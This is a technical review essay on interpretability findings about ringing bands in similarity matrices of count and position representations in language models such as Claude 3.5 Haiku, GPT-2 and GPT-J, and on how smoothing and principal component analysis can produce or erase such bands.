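When Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence between two months, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other words supply the information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

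Karkada and colleagues include the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku among the shapes their principle should explain. But the theorems don't cover it in their current form, because a character count isn't a word and has no co-occurrence statistics of its own.

### Ripples without ringing

A curve with enough dimensions to reproduce an exponential kernel ripples, but its similarity matrix does not ring before centring. When similarity depends only on lag, the matrix can't ring unless the curve ripples, because ringing requires at least two frequencies and so a curve more complicated than a circle.

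An exponential kernel also spreads the variation over too many components to match Haiku. With this kernel, the six strongest components hold about 65% of the variation at σ = 0.2. Their share rises towards about 91% as σ grows and the component strengths approach the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. In Haiku, six components hold 95%, although uneven spacing along the curve could account for part of the difference.

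### Symmetries other than a shift

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the theory from shifts along a line or circle to any group of symmetries, meaning rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. The group determines which functions replace sines and cosines, and the strength of each function depends on the text.

The months served as a check. In a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, the average co-occurrence at each lag explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months. The predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.96 with the learned vectors, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

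The new case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Musicians can shift a chord up or down, or invert it, which swaps major and minor. Treating all chord pairs related by these moves as equivalent explained 82% of the variation in co-occurrence, and none of 2,000 random relabellings explained nearly as much. The strongest wave completes five cycles over the twelve semitones. In its plane, chords one semitone apart have a cosine of −0.87, while chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart have a cosine of +0.87. Listing the chords by semitone therefore gives rapidly alternating bands, while listing them by fifths gives a single slow wave. Only the order differs, so a fast wave in a similarity matrix may only mean that the rows follow a different order from the encoding.

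The third case was a sphere, with stars and constellations placed by their positions in the sky. Their co-occurrence may depend only on the angle between them. If so, the profile is a sum of Legendre polynomials, the counterpart of cosine waves on a sphere, again with non-negative weights. In Mistral Large 2, the components for 188 objects appeared in the predicted order, from slow to fast variation across the sky, and five of the seven models examined showed this ordering. Angular separation explained about half of the variation in the similarity matrix, so other factors also have a large effect on these vectors. The theorems are about word embeddings, and applying them to language models relies on observed matches like this one.

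### Number codes that repeat every ten

Numbers written in base ten often have a different spectrum, with a few fixed periods. For example, with equally strong waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, the profile from lag 0 to lag 5 is 1, 0.04, 0.17, −0.71, 0.17, −0.33. The values then repeat in reverse order, returning to 1 at lag 10. These waves give numbers with the same last digit the same vector, so the bands are as strong at lag 90 as at lag 10.

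Real models add slower components that distinguish 13 from 23. As Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, showed, the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, fit a generalised helix:

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry is a straight line, each period adds a circle, and the fitted matrix C maps them into the model's internal space. GPT-J's cosine matrix has clear bands every ten numbers, but the distance between vectors keeps growing with lag, at a decreasing rate, so the helix never closes on itself.

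Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J uses the helix to add. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's internal vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.2 over the unaltered run, compared with 8.3 for the right number's actual vector and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

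*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar codes in six language models from three families, whose number vectors are wave-like with a few dominant frequencies. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a model that learned multiplication also had such a code. It arranged the ten digits as a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. In a prism built only from the waves with periods 5 and 2, how close two digits sit has little to do with how close they are in value. Digits 0 and 5 sit at matching corners of the two pentagons, and 0 and 4 are neighbours on the even one.

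Bands with period 10 don't guarantee that the model can use the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and probed the vectors for the last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a newer recurrent network 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance even though its period-10 waves and their overtones were stronger than the transformer's.

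These waves measure only how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit groups are. If the vectors within each group scatter widely along the directions in which these averages differ, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Averaging a similarity matrix by lag also removes much of this scatter, so the repeating profile can be clean even when the code is useless for reading the last digit of a single number.

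Digit codes differ from ringing in that their bands need not fade with lag and stay 10 numbers apart however many numbers the matrix covers. Sparse sampling can hide this repetition, since a matrix of only every tenth number would not show it.

### Neighbouring tokens that share context

A bright diagonal can also appear when the model encodes no count at all. In sliding-window attention, each token collects information only from the last w tokens, itself included. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, work out the consequence for an untrained model, where attention is roughly even and the collected vectors are unrelated to one another. Each output is then a moving average. With a window of 64, neighbouring outputs share 63 of their 64 terms, outputs two steps apart share 62, and so on. The expected profile is

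s(d) = 1 − d/w for lags up to w, and zero beyond.

This is the same triangular peak as in the ten-coordinate example, where w was 10. It gives a single diagonal band without ringing. Uneven attention changes the shape of the peak, but attention weights are never negative, so averaging unrelated vectors can't produce dark bands by itself.

Ordinary global attention averages over all earlier tokens, so the effect fades as the text gets longer. At position 1,000, two outputs ten tokens apart share 99% of their terms, so nearby lags are almost impossible to tell apart.

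Dawes and colleagues found that training strengthened the local pattern in models with up to 350 million parameters that alternate between the two kinds of attention. Similarity fell more steeply with distance after training, and most steeply with small windows. The global layers learned to use this decline as a signal of relative position. Dawes and colleagues cite earlier probes that could not read a token's absolute position from models of this type.

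These profiles compare individual tokens within a text. Mean activation vectors average over many unrelated texts, which shrinks the shared content. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so what remains can still form a diagonal band if the averages contain no stronger signal of position.

### From similarity back to distance

Modell and colleagues hypothesize that the cosine between the encodings of two nearby values equals g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases as its input increases from zero. They prove that, under this hypothesis, the length of any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the distance covered in the values.

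The hypothesis has to be local because ringing can give two different lags the same cosine. In the encoding with five equally strong dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 occurs at about lag 27 and again at about lag 65, so the cosine alone doesn't determine the lag. The same problem occurs in real data. Modell and colleagues found that cosines between the text embeddings of distant dates of the year did not match the distances between the dates.

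The theorem about path length still holds, because path length is a sum of small steps. Near lag 0 the five-dimensional profile is approximately 1 − θ², so g′(0) = −1 when distance is measured as the angle θ, and the curve is √2 times as long as a plain circle. Each step from one count to the next has the same length, about 3.4 degrees. Adding up the steps along the curve therefore recovers the lag, even where the cosine between the two points is ambiguous.

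To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, route length correlated with calendar distance at 0.97. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the relationship became linear only when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), which raised the correlation to 0.99. The model spaces recent years further apart, so similarity depends on lag only after this relabelling. The bands in Claude 3.5 Haiku widen, so a different scale might straighten its matrix too.

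An exponential kernel violates the smoothness assumption. At small lags, the distance between two vectors grows with the square root of the lag. Halving the spacing between values doubles the number of steps but shortens each one by a factor of only about 1.4, so the curve's measured length grows without limit as the spacing shrinks. Keeping only a few components removes the fastest ripples and makes the length finite. Modell and colleagues usually needed a low-dimensional projection before distances along the curve matched a simple scale, but they attribute this to other aspects of meaning in the remaining components.

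## In which language models have ringing bands been found?

The most detailed evidence of ringing comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it appears for character counts and for the rows and columns of tables. Researchers saw similar bands years earlier in the position vectors of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Some other models with the same kind of position vectors lack the bands, and size alone does not predict which models have them.

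### Three matrices from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues compared mean activation vectors, probes and sparse-feature directions for the same character counts. The 150 mean vectors, taken from layer 2, are averages over very unequal amounts of data. The prose comes in 28 versions, each with a different line width. All of them contain the smallest counts, but only the widest contains counts above 145. Narrow versions also have more lines, so if every version contains the same text, the smallest counts occur more than 70 times as often as the largest. The lower right corner of the matrix, which compares the largest counts, is therefore the least reliable part.

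The 150 probes have a typical error of about five characters. The team first plotted each probe's average response to tokens at every count. The plot has a bright diagonal with two faint bands on each side, because each probe's response falls away from its peak and then rebounds. This plot compares probes with activations, so it is not a similarity matrix, but the cosines between the probes show a similar pattern.

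The sparse-feature directions come from a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers several layers of a model at once. The team averaged each feature's activity at every count and kept ten features whose activity varied strongly and smoothly. The resulting 10-by-10 matrix has only 45 pairs of different features, so its bands are much coarser. Each step from one feature to the next covers more characters at high counts, where the features respond to wider ranges.

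All three matrices show ringing. Because the methods differ, the ringing is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. The mean vectors involve no trained probe, and the crosscoder learned its features without count labels, although the team used the counts to select ten of them. However, all three matrices come from the same model.

The three sets of vectors also differ in detail. Six principal components capture 95% of the variation among the mean vectors but 82% among the probe weights. When the team rebuilt every internal vector from the ten features alone and averaged the results by count, the new curve followed the original mean vectors closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their combination represents the counts between them.

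### Missing details about centring

Gurnee and colleagues do not say whether they centred any of these vectors, or projected them onto a few principal components, before computing the cosines. They describe a six-component projection for their plots of the curve, but do not connect it with the matrices. Their one remark about centring concerns a different analysis, of the characters remaining on a line and the length of the next word. They link to a notebook in the passage on the idealised ring of 150 values, but not beside the matrices from Haiku.

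Residual stream vectors have a component in common that would usually keep their cosines positive, so the negative cosines between the mean vectors suggest that the team removed it, by centring or in some other way. Negative cosines are weaker evidence of this for the probes and the feature directions, because neither has to contain the common component. Anyone comparing Haiku's bands with those of another model needs to know whether the vectors were centred, since centring changes which pairs count as dissimilar.

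### Wider bands at high counts and sharper bands in later layers

Haiku's bands widen towards high counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this dilation and compare it with how brains represent numbers, where responses to larger numbers are also broader. They suggest that dictionaries of different sizes agree on the ranges because the start of the line acts as an anchor from which the features spread out.

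The dictionaries also contain features that depend on more than the count. Three of them are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly when the line is about to end. A similarity matrix with one row per count averages over these differences.

The bands probably sharpen from layer 0 to layer 3 because of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. In layer 0, the output of each main counting head lies almost along a straight line, and the outputs form a curve only when several are added together. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the last line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, with a correction for long or short tokens.

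Heads in layer 1 perform a similar calculation but can also use the estimate from layer 0, and their individual outputs are already curved. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the two layers reach 0.97. The bands sharpen as the estimate improves, which fits the idea that faster waves carry finer distinctions. However, the published comparison across layers uses only probes, and a cleaner signal could make these sharper even if the underlying curve kept the same shape.

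### Other quantities in Haiku, and a related case in Llama

Gurnee and colleagues compared a separate set of 150 line-width probes with the character-count probes, in a matrix with widths along one side and counts along the other. In the residual stream, each width best matched the equal count, but with a cosine of only about 0.25. The team then passed both sets of probes through the weights of a boundary head, an attention head that detects the approaching end of a line. The highest cosines rose to nearly 1 and moved off the diagonal, so each width best matched a slightly smaller count. The matrix also had ringing on either side of this match.

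The same probes showed almost no structure after passing through a randomly chosen head in the same layer, so multiplying count probes by a model's weights does not always produce bands.

The team also found ringing in probes trained on tables. On 20 synthetic tables, they first found features that respond to a particular row or column at the vertical bars between cells. They then trained probes for row and column numbers on larger tables. The similarities between these probes show ringing, and the first three principal components trace the baseball-seam curve. The similarities are cosines according to the text but inner products according to the figure's caption. Inner products also depend on the lengths of the probes' weight vectors, so if some were longer than others, parts of the matrix would be brighter without any change in direction.

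The published evidence for how the model encodes the number of characters in a token is a curve through its average initial token vectors for each length from 1 to 14. Three components account for 70% of the variation in these averages. The curve follows a circle in two of the components and oscillates in the third.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* reports a slight rebound outside Anthropic's models, in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers centred the queries and keys for target lengths from 5 to 49 before comparing them.

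### Position vectors in GPT-2

Older language models allow a more direct test. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in its input and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. These position vectors are part of the model's weights, so an analyst can compare them without averaging activations or training a probe. However, they encode token position rather than character count.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, published cosine similarity matrices for the position vectors of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next token from earlier ones. GPT-2's matrix had clear periodic bands. In BERT's, only nearby positions were similar, and the pattern broke at position 128. Wang and Chen attribute the break to BERT's training, which used 128-token texts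 first and 512-token texts later. RoBERTa's matrix resembled BERT's but had some non-periodic structure near the diagonal.

They also used linear regression to recover each position from its vector. Over 512 positions, the average error was about 1 position for GPT-2, 6 for RoBERTa and 34 for BERT. Error rates for predicting which of two positions came later were 1.6%, 7.2% and 19.7%, respectively. GPT-2, the model with the bands, thus encoded position most precisely. The variation among its vectors was also concentrated in far fewer dimensions than the variation among BERT's.

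Their fourth matrix came from a fixed formula, the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer. It fills each vector with sines and cosines of different frequencies. For vectors with D entries, the cosine between two positions at lag d is

s(d) = average of cos(d / 10000^(2j/D)) over j = 0, 1, …, D/2 − 1.

With D = 768, this gives similarities of 0.97 at lag 1, 0.68 at lag 10, 0.44 at lag 100 and 0.26 at lag 500. Wang and Chen describe this matrix as periodic too, but its similarities decline over a long range of lags with very small ripples. They never fall below the level they settle at for large lags, so the matrix does not have ringing in the sense used for Haiku.

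Gurnee and colleagues credit Adam Yedidia's 2023 posts with one of the earliest observations of both ringing and a helix in GPT-2's position vectors. Wang and Chen published their matrices three years earlier but didn't plot a curve. A helix combines a circle with a straight line. If its radius and turning rate are constant, the circle adds a steady wave to the similarities, which produces evenly repeated bands that don't fade. If the curve turns faster in some places than in others, the waves in different rows fall out of step at long lags, so the bands can still fade when similarities are averaged by lag. Determining whether GPT-2's pattern is ringing therefore requires checking single rows as well as the average profile.

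*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same kind of structure in a very small model. The dot products between position vectors fall as positions move apart and then oscillate, and the vectors form a helix. The first and last positions, 0 and 1023, do not fit the pattern. The earliest vectors are also longer than the later ones, which affects dot products but not cosine similarities. The model has no multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of a transformer besides attention layers, so the bands do not require them.

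### OPT, Galactica and models without bands

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared position vectors across several families of models. They plotted each model's matrix of cosine similarities and the average similarity at each distance between positions. GPT-2 had periodic bands at every size. In Meta's OPT family, the model with 350 million parameters had them, but those with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion did not.

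Galactica, a family of models trained on academic papers, showed a different trend. Its versions with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters had periodic bands, while similarity in the 6.7-billion version was closer to a simple decline. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code. Its 110-million version had different bands from those of GPT-2 at a similar size, and its 1.5-billion version had another pattern. Neither the architecture nor the number of parameters determines the pattern by itself.

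Luo and Love also examined versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles with the tokens in normal, reversed or scrambled order. In each case, similarity declined weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and returned to zero. The dip forms a single dark band, without the later rebound that ringing requires. The band also appeared after training on scrambled text, so it cannot depend on normal word order.

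Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a next-token model with 89 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In the cosine matrix for its 256 positions, similarity declines away from the diagonal, and Halvdansson reports no further bands. This is at most a mild counterexample, because GPT-2 has 1,024 positions and a wave with a long period might not be visible over a quarter of that range.

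Wang and Chen suggested that encoders need only rough positions because they are given the text on both sides of a missing word, while models that predict the next token need precise ones. That could explain the difference between BERT and GPT-2, but not why some versions of OPT and Galactica, which also predict the next token, have no periodic bands.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Larger models in these families have longer vectors and thus more room for positions, so if a shortage caused the bands, they would probably disappear as models grow. They do in Galactica, but in GPT-2 they persist at every size, and in OPT the smallest model lacks them while the next one up has them. A shortage could still be the cause if models differ in how many dimensions they devote to position, but the matrices alone can't show why they would.

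Luo and Love doubt that the bands reflect units of text such as sentences or paragraphs, because the peaks lie at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the oscillations help a model tell distant positions apart or are an artifact of training.

This comparison is not possible in many newer models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, because they have no table of position vectors. They use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these models, researchers have to return to averaged activations and probes.

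### The T-Tech study of open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot recompute its matrices. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026) repeated part of the line-breaking study on models with public weights. The team took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. They labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break, then fitted a linear regression to the internal vectors at every layer.

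To compare models with different tokenizers, they counted any token containing a line break as a correct prediction where a break belonged. The main results for the seven models they probed are:

| Model | Best linear R² | Layer | Variation in three components | Line-break accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% | not given |
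| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% across the family |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% across the family |

A better linear fit did not always mean better line breaking. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but placed far fewer breaks correctly. Gemma-3-4B had a low R², although its family did well at the task. A low R² does not mean that the count is absent, because a linear regression can miss a count that a model encodes along a strongly bent curve.

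Model size did not determine behaviour either. The largest GPT-2 reached only 19.7%, while the smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the composition of the training data and exposure to formatted text matter more.

GPT-2's vectors for token position have clear bands, but its internal vectors encode character count poorly. Bands for one quantity are therefore weak evidence of how the same model represents another.

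### A period as long as the line

T-Tech also estimated how fast the count curve turns. They averaged the internal vectors for each count, plotted the averages in the plane of the first two principal components, and measured the angle at each count. A straight-line fit of angle against count gave a period of 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. T-Tech gives these periods in tokens, but the counts are in characters.

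The periods near 155 almost equal the range of the data, since every line has at most 150 characters. T-Tech notes this match. A curve that makes about one turn between the lowest and highest counts has a period close to the range, and smooth data tend to produce waves of about that length whatever they encode.

The curves may not complete even one turn. Llama-3.1-8B's average step is 1.94 degrees, which adds up to about 290 degrees over 149 steps. A period normally describes a repeating pattern, and here there is no second turn to compare with the first. If wrapping the same documents at 80 characters reduced the fitted period to about 80, that would show the period is not a fixed property of the model. For GPT-2, even the direction of rotation was uncertain, because only 57.7% of its steps went the same way as the average, compared with 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

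The single line width also makes it impossible to tell a code for the characters already used from one for the characters remaining, because a count of 40 on a 150-character line always leaves 110. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width from 15 to 150 characters, which makes the two quantities at least partly independent.

T-Tech published plots of the curves in principal components but no similarity matrices. These plots do not establish ringing, because similar-looking curves can produce damped bands, one slow wave or a plain decline, depending on the strength of the faster waves. In six of the seven models, three components hold at least 93.9% of the variation, whereas Haiku needs about six for 95%. If most of that variation lies in the plane where the curve makes a single turn, the centred cosine matrix would be close to one slow wave. Similarity would be lowest at separations of about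 half the range and rise towards the corners, because the two ends of the curve would lie close together.

T-Tech's sparse features resemble Haiku's more closely. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the 20 features that vary most with the count peak at points spread across almost the whole line. For instance, one feature in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. When T-Tech projected the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features, the projected curve nearly matched the original for Llama and Gemma, but the match was weaker for GPT-2. T-Tech did not publish a matrix of cosines between the directions of these features, which would allow a comparison with Haiku's matrix.

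The table below sets out the published evidence by model and quantity.

| Model | Quantity | Object compared | Similarity matrix shown? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Character count | Mean vectors, probes and feature directions | Yes | Ringing that widens with the count |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line width against character count | Probes passed through a boundary head | Yes | Shifted central band with ringing |
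| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Table row and column | Probes | Yes | Ringing |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Position against target length | Centred queries and keys | Yes | Central band, dip and slight rebound |
| GPT-2, all sizes | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Periodic bands |
| Two-layer attention-only model | Token position | Position vectors (dot products) | Yes | Decline, then oscillation |
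| OPT, 350 million | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Periodic bands |
| OPT, other sizes | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | No periodic bands |
| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Periodic bands |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Nearly steady decline |
| CodeParrot, 110 million | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Periodic bands unlike GPT-2's |
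| BERT and RoBERTa | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Similarity mainly between neighbours |
| TinyStories model, 89 million | Token position | Position vectors | Yes | Decline, no ringing reported |
| T-Tech's open models | Character count | Mean vectors in principal components | No | Curves; about one turn or less where fitted |

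## Can smoothing or principal component analysis create the bands?

Ordinary smoothing, which averages the vectors of neighbouring counts, widens the bright diagonal but doesn't create dark bands beside it. Filters that subtract a baseline or cut off fast waves abruptly can produce ringing from pure noise. Principal component analysis only rotates centred vectors, so their similarity matrix stays the same if the analyst keeps every component and doesn't rescale any. Dropping weak components changes little, but rescaling the rest to equal strength can produce ringing from almost any smooth data.

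### Averaging neighbouring counts

Suppose the vectors for the counts are pure noise, with many independent dimensions and no relation between one count and the next. Smoothing replaces each noise vector u(i) with a weighted sum of its neighbours,

v(i) = Σ a(k) u(i + k).

Two smoothed vectors resemble each other only through the noise vectors they share. Their expected similarity at lag d is therefore

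r(d) = Σ a(k) a(k + d) / Σ a(k)².

For an equal-weight moving average over w counts, r(d) falls linearly as 1 − d/w up to lag w and is zero beyond it. Sliding-window attention produces the same triangle. A wider window gives a wider triangle, as TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)* illustrates with windows of 4 and 20.

If no weight is negative, r(d) can't be negative either, so the expected matrix has one bright band and no dark ones. Smoothing with these weights also can't make a non-negative profile of dot products negative when the vectors are not noise, because it replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it.

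A single matrix can still depart from this expectation by chance. With D equally strong dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√D, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.41 for six. Smoothing also correlates the deviations of neighbouring entries, so the matrix shows patches about as wide as the smoothing window.

*The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations* (McElroy, 2012) examines the extreme case, a single dimension. McElroy summed each run of four random numbers to make a series of 50 values. Values more than three steps apart share no random numbers, so their true correlation is zero, but the measured correlations still formed a smooth wave at long lags. Some of its peaks exceeded ±0.28, the usual 95% limit for unrelated numbers. None reached ±0.46, the correct limit for a series smoothed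 this way.

McElroy also explained the shape of the measured profile. Beyond the window, it behaves like noise passed through the same filter twice, once forwards and once backwards, so slow smoothing produces slow waves. The height of these waves is inversely proportional to the square root of the series length. A similarity matrix based on thousands of dimensions averages many such series, which nearly cancels the waves. A matrix based on a handful of dimensions averages too few series to do this.

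Each mean activation vector from Claude 3.5 Haiku is an average over tokens with the same count, so the averaging doesn't mix neighbouring counts. The model's errors in estimating the count may still blur the means. If tokens at a true count of 40 have internal estimates scattered from 35 to 45, their mean is a weighted average over that stretch of the curve. The weights are proportions of tokens and can't be negative, so this blurring would weaken ringing and could not create it.

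### Filters with negative weights

Analysts often subtract a local baseline to remove slow drift. Suppose they average the noise vectors over 9 counts and then subtract the average over 27 counts. The combined weights are positive for the central 9 counts and negative for the 9 on each side. The expected profile now crosses zero between lags 5 and 6, falls to −0.67 at lag 9, rises to +0.17 at lag 18 and returns to zero at lag 27. The dip at lag 9 occurs because the positive weights for one count overlap the negative weights for the other. At lag 18, only negative weights overlap, and their products are positive. The matrix therefore has a dark band and a fainter bright one on each side of the diagonal, although the original vectors had no structure.

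Removing a straight-line trend has a similar effect on a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that the remainder looks periodic, with a period 0.83 times the sample length. Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, plotted spectra for samples of 32, 64 and 128 values and put the peak at 1.265 cycles over the whole sample, or a period 0.79 times its length. For 150 counts, these periods would be about 125 and 119 counts. An analyst who removes the linear part of a count encoding to study its bends could therefore find a wave whose length depends mainly on the range of counts in the data.

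A sharp low-pass filter, which removes every wave faster than some limit and leaves the slower ones at full strength, can imitate Haiku's pattern even more closely. If we apply one to noise vectors for 150 values on a circle and keep only the constant and the waves with one and two cycles, the expected profile is exactly the earlier one for five equally strong dimensions. The filtered vectors also lie in five dimensions, however many the noise had, so the filter produces both the bands and the low dimension that might seem to confirm them.

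Economists face the same problem when they isolate business cycles. The study *Hide-and-Seek with time-series filters* compared five standard filters on simulated economies with known trends, cycles and shocks. Two of the filters, Baxter–King and Christiano–Fitzgerald, caused Gibbs ringing.

### The Slutsky–Yule effect

The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky published the classic warning about smoothing in 1927. An English version appeared as Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*. Slutsky applied a moving average to random numbers from a public lottery. The result rose and fell in waves that, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, could not be distinguished from business cycles. Also in 1927, the British statistician Udny Yule obtained regular-looking cycles from a different process, in which each value depended on the previous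 two and a random shock. Waves that arise from smoothed random numbers are now called the Slutsky–Yule effect.

These waves are irregular, unlike ringing. One dimension of a set of smoothed vectors might have consecutive peaks at counts 30 and 52, while another has peaks at other counts and with different spacing. Each dimension looks wavy when plotted alone, but their contributions to the similarity matrix largely cancel at long lags and leave the triangle. An analyst could therefore mistake the waves for ringing when plotting single dimensions against the count, but would not when looking at the full matrix.

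Pollock objects to the claim that filters create cycles, because random numbers already contain waves of every frequency and a filter only strengthens some and weakens others. The objection is partly about words, but it also gives the right way to predict what a filter does to a similarity matrix. A filter's gain is the factor by which it scales a wave, and the wave's weight in the spectrum changes by the square of the gain. Filtering noise produces a single broad band if the gain fades gradually across frequencies, and ringing if the gain has a sharp edge.

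### How smoothing erases bands

A moving average over w counts multiplies a wave with period p by

sin(πw/p) / (w sin(π/p)).

San José State University notes derive the continuous version of this factor. It is zero whenever a whole number of cycles fits into the window, because the highs and lows cancel. A ten-number average completely removes waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, so smoothing GPT-J's number vectors this way would erase the bands that repeat every ten numbers and wrongly suggest that the model doesn't encode digits.

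Smoothing weakens ringing like Haiku's less because its waves are slower. Six components on an interval include waves of up to about three cycles, so the fastest has a period of about 50 counts. Averaging over ten counts leaves 88% of that wave's weight, but averaging over thirty leaves only 25%. Heavy smoothing can therefore remove the outer bands and make a rippled curve look like a plain arc.

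### Waves among the principal components

PCA finds the strongest patterns of variation, which in smooth data are usually waves. This is because waves are the eigenvectors when similarity depends only on distance, as explained earlier for circulant matrices. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, finds the same correspondence in physics for particles on a regular grid.

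Many unrelated datasets therefore have nearly identical components. Maxwell Shinn called the result phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper on neuroscience data. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) describe two causes, smoothness in time or space and a signal that occurs slightly earlier in some recordings than in others. If a bump f(t) shifts by a small amount δ, it changes by about −δf′(t), and the slope f′ is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other. The leading component then has a peak and a trough even though no recording oscillates.

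Geneticists had a similar dispute over maps of human variation. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues plotted principal components of gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Later work showed that PCA generally produces such patterns when nearby populations are genetically similar, so they can appear whether or not a particular migration occurred.

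When the data lie along a line, plotting the second component against the first gives an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out why. They placed n points evenly along a line and set the dissimilarity between points i and j to

1 − exp(−|i − j|/n).

This measure follows the true distance for close pairs but grows more slowly for distant ones, so it is accurate mainly over short distances. After centring, the components are sine and cosine waves with eigenvalues 1/(1 + a²), where a sets the frequency. The strongest component is a sine with a ≈ 3.67, which completes 0.58 of a cycle over the range and has an eigenvalue of 0.07. The second is a cosine with a ≈ 6.39, which completes just over one cycle and has an eigenvalue of 0.02.

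None of these components adds a band to the matrix. The similarities in this example come from an exponential kernel, like those for historical years, so they decline steadily with lag before centring.

### Six components of a random walk

A random walk makes the point about dimension. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. The path has no plan, but its components are nearly perfect cosines. Component k completes k half-cycles over the walk, and its share of the variation approaches

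6 / (π²k²)

as the walk gets longer. The first component holds about 61%, the second 15%, the third 7% and the first six together about 91%. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, provided that the steps spread over enough dimensions.

The steepness comes from adding up the steps. The steps contain all frequencies equally, but a running sum lets slow waves build up while the positive and negative parts of fast waves cancel. The resulting amplitude is proportional to 1/k, so the variance is proportional to 1/k².

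Haiku's 95% is therefore not far above what a random walk with no special shape would give. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed walks with momentum, where each step is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random part. For 150 steps and a fraction of 0.7, which makes the walk slightly smoother, their formula puts about 95% of the variation in six components, matching Haiku's figure. A high share of the variation in a few components shows that the vectors change smoothly with the count, which they would do whether their curve served a purpose or came from random drift.

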